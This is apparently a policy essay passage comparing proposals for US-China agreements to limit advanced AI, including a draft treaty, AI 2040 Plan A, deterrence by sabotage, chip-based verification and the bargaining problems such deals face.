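*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from November 2025 that starts with the United States and China instead. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Every member would stop advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train.

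Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at half their top speed, would take about four years to reach the banned level of computation. Members could keep using existing AI and develop narrow systems, possibly including medical ones. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips, and members could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, disrupt a forbidden project.

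The main benefit of the agreement Scher and colleagues propose is survival. They accept that the United States would give up its lead and that everyone would forgo some useful AI. The United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body that runs the system. A council of the two countries would also approve surprise inspections by consensus, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Each could still monitor the other with its own satellites and spies.

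*AI 2040: Plan A* is a more detailed proposal that puts much more weight on shared benefits. Its publisher, the nonprofit AI Futures Project, calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. The United States and China would declare their computing power and pause new training. They would resume under rules that, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, require leading companies to publish their algorithms. Both countries would keep to the same limit on AI's abilities, which would rise over time. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI as capable as the best human experts, and use it to cure diseases and work out how to make superintelligence safe. They would build superintelligence around 2040.

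*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes a deal in which other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth, but would have little say in decisions. The United States and China would enforce the agreement by making themselves vulnerable to each other. American data centres would sit in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips in each would stop working unless the other government kept sending them permission. If one side cheated, the other could cut off its chips and destroy its data centres.

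Daniel Kokotajlo's team wrote the plan. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he argues that it would replace a breakneck race with about a decade of slower, more open development. The extra time would go to making AI safe, spreading its benefits and keeping power from concentrating in a few hands.

### Restraint by threat

States could also try to restrain each other without sharing anything. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for example, describes an arrangement in which each state threatens to sabotage its rival's AI project. Each state enforces the arrangement itself. It needs to know roughly what its rival is building, but it doesn't have to agree to a treaty, open its laboratories or believe its rival's promises.

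That makes deterrence easier to start than any of the bargains, and it could exist alongside them. But deterrence gives a state no reason to welcome its rival's progress. Even a medical data centre could become a target if the rival suspected it had a second purpose. A state that stays within the limits only avoids attack, whereas under Plan A it would also gain access to better AI.

### Why a free cure is a poor reward

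Suppose China values AI-designed cures at 10 points and could gain 6 points by secretly breaking a limit on AI. If the United States publishes the cures, China gets the 10 points whether or not it cheats, so it gains by cheating. If the United States would withhold the cures if it caught China cheating, China would have a reason to comply, because getting caught would lose it 10 points and cheating would gain it only 6. Whether China complies also depends on how likely it is to get caught. If China expected the United States to detect cheating only half the time, its expected loss would be 5 points, less than the 6 it would gain, so it would still cheat.

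A cure works as a reward only if its supplier can take it away, and the more easily the supplier can do that, the less the cure is a shared good. Most cures would be hard to take away, because Chinese chemists can copy many drugs once they know the structure, and a government in a serious conflict might ignore foreign patents. Access to AI models is easier to cut off, but it is a weak reward while anyone can download a Chinese model only a few months behind the best American ones. Suppliers of nuclear technology have lost influence in a similar way. Brennan (2025), in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership*, argues that as the United States loses its dominance in nuclear exports, it also loses its ability to shape other countries' rules on safety and weapons.

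Computing time is a much better reward than knowledge, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a user at once. New chips are also useful, since a country that stops receiving them falls behind within a few years. Canada could not take back what it had taught India about nuclear technology, but a supplier of computing time has less to take back. The best rewards therefore have more in common with the technology that makes governments nervous than with the cures that make benefit sharing appealing.

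Using medicine as a reward also raises a moral objection. Withholding a cancer drug because a government hid chips would punish patients who had no part in the decision, and in China they could not vote the government out. Amodei himself writes that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched developed countries and did little for poorer ones. He thinks that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. But if a poor country refused to support his coalition, the coalition would have to either deny that country's patients the benefits or give up its leverage.

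Governments could exempt medicine and use only chips, computing time and trade as rewards. Sanctions often contain such an exemption, but it doesn't always work. American sanctions on Iran allow sales of medicine, but many banks have refused to handle the payments for fear of penalties, and Iranian patients have had trouble getting some drugs. For infectious diseases, a threat to withhold treatment would be hard to believe, because an outbreak can spread to the country making the threat.

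### Checking what the chips are doing

Most proposals to verify an AI agreement begin with chips, because they are expensive and few companies can make them. TSMC alone produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), which also warns against relying on developers' own reports. Inspectors at a few factories could record where new chips go. Finding existing chips is harder, but manufacturers' sales records could help, as could the electricity use of big data centres, which use as much as a city.

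Inspectors then have to learn what the chips are doing without stealing the models on them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that this could be possible for data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Each country would install specialised monitoring devices in its data centres, and the two countries would build a separate centre that both trusted to run calculations privately. The devices could keep sealed records of the chips' work, and the trusted centre could rerun a random sample of that work and report only whether the work broke the rules.

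Inspectors can catch a large violation by checking a small random sample of jobs. If a forbidden project needs 300 separate jobs and inspectors recheck 1% of all jobs at random, the chance that they miss all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This assumes that the records are complete and that the cheater cannot disguise the jobs.

Chips that never enter the system are a bigger problem. Plan A estimates that the two powers could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Both figures are guesses about a search nobody has tried. Progress in algorithms could also shorten that decade. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 27 chips would need only one after three years,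 and a limit of 16 chips per unmonitored cluster would be far too loose.

For that reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban some research. Research is much harder to check than a data centre, since an algorithm can exist in one person's head. They would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with the people who have the necessary skills, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide. Plan A instead makes research public, so that everyone can see a dangerous idea, including anyone running a secret project.

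American policy groups have suggested starting on verification now. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, published before the September 2026 talks, proposed that the two governments define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. IFP, a think tank in Washington, wants them to use the AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. Neither step requires either government to accept limits yet, but reaching an agreement in a crisis would take much longer if nobody had built the tools to check it.

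### What the leader does after winning

The NPT gives reason to worry that a leader might stop sharing once it no longer needs its partner. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 by 1986, even though the nuclear powers had promised to work towards disarmament. The other members could do little, and in 1995 they gave up much of their leverage by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely. Stocks have since fallen a long way, mostly because the Cold War ended. Bunn and Malin argue that other countries will support tougher measures against the spread of weapons only if the nuclear powers make drastic cuts of their own.

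Amodei's and Belfield's plans both have this weakness. China would receive its benefits after the democracies had secured their lead, and would have to trust them not to add new conditions later. Plan A handles the commitment problem better, because from the start each side holds something the other values. An American government that stopped sharing would risk losing its data centres in Mongolia.

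Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* questions whether anyone would carry out that threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. To stop the Americans from rebuilding quickly, it would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. The Americans might already have hidden a copy of their best model elsewhere. China might well decide to race instead. Fear of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking in nuclear deterrence, but under Plan A it could keep China from punishing a cheat.

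The plan would also make a breakdown more dangerous over time, because total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make AI improve itself about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, a race to superintelligence would therefore run about 25 times faster than it would have without the deal. In 2040 it would run about 600 times faster, so a process that would have taken a year could be over in less than a day. Forethought suggests limiting the growth of computing power instead and allowing slow progress in software, though it is not sure this would be safer.

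*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, argues that a breakdown of the deal is probably a greater risk than secret projects. Arms control offers few precedents for an agreement that has to last until 2040 without a lapse. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after less than three years, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026.

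### How to divide the gains

Even two governments that trusted each other would have to agree on how to divide AI's benefits. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon showed that conditions that help states keep an agreement can make it harder to reach one. Governments that expect a deal to last have more to lose by cheating, but also more to gain by holding out for better terms.

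Suppose a deal on AI would produce 10 points a year, and each side insists on 6 for itself and 4 for the other. Either side could gain 20 points by cheating once, but that would end the deal. If the deal can last only three years, keeping it is worth at most 18 points, so both sides would cheat. If it can last 30 years, keeping it is worth at least 120 points, so neither would cheat.

But a longer deal also gives each state reason to hold out longer for better terms. A state that concedes at once gets 4 points in every year, while one that holds out until its rival gives in gets 6 points in each year that remains. Holding out is therefore better only if the rival gives in within one year for a three-year deal, or within ten years for a 30-year deal. If both governments reason this way, they may spend those years racing. They would settle sooner if the race were seriously dangerous, because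 every year of delay would carry a risk of disaster as well as the loss of 4 points.

Plan A, for example, would give rivals a lot to argue about. The table uses Forethought's figures for the plan's shares of world computing power and assumes that the total grows 10,000-fold by 2040.

| | Share before the deal | Share in 2040 | Growth in its own computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 80% | 35% | about 4,400-fold |
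| **China** | 8% | 20% | 25,000-fold |
| **Other countries** | 12% | 45% | 37,500-fold |

Everyone gains enormously from the deal, as Eric Drexler would hope. But the American lead over China shrinks from ten to one to less than two to one, and Joseph Grieco would expect Washington to resist that. Each percentage point of the 2040 total is a hundred times the computing power the whole world had before the deal, so neither side would readily give one up.

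China may not feel it needs such a deal. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads in batteries, drones, robots and electricity, and may not expect a short American lead in AI to be fatal. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement. That is fair, but it also means that whichever side is ahead has a reason to wait.

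The same essay criticises the plan for having no procedure to settle disputes. In one episode of the scenario, the two countries disagree about whether a new training method is safe, and their presidents shout at and threaten each other until Xi Jinping gives way. Their alternative to settling would be to destroy each other's data centres. Plan A's author replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited better ideas. A panel of outside experts might help with technical questions, but neither power would easily accept its verdict on a matter of survival.

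### Distrust of the governments themselves

Many people would object to these bargains because of who would run them. Forethought's second-largest worry about Plan A, after the deal breaking down, is that it would let China catch up in algorithms and come much closer in computing power. If the agreement then failed, China's industrial strength could help it win, and a single dictator might end up controlling the world. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover more than it increases the risk of a global dictatorship.

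Chinese officials have reasons to distrust Washington too, since one American president can abandon what another has signed. In a reply to comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the essay's author writes that Beijing might also reject Plan A for fear that an unstable American president would set off the destruction of both countries' data centres. Other countries might distrust both powers. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the two governments would at first decide how far everyone else's AI could advance, and a country that was not in the race would have to accept their choice between safety and faster cures.

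Some critics fear what governments would do to their own citizens. Under Plan A, officials could monitor most of what people and businesses ask of AI, because the system needs access to the data centres and guarantees full privacy for only a small part of their use. The plan's defenders argue, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* and elsewhere, that critics exaggerate the threat. Tracking chips is much less intrusive than reading what people type into them, but the plan requires both. A government that wanted to spy on its citizens could also drop the privacy rules without breaking its agreement with the other power.

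Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the monitoring in their treaty, but they consider the alternative worse. They estimate that if a company built an obedient superintelligence without such an agreement, one to ten people might control it. This comparison is strongest for someone who expects superintelligence soon, while someone who doubts that it is coming would see two governments gaining new surveillance powers to prevent something that might never happen.
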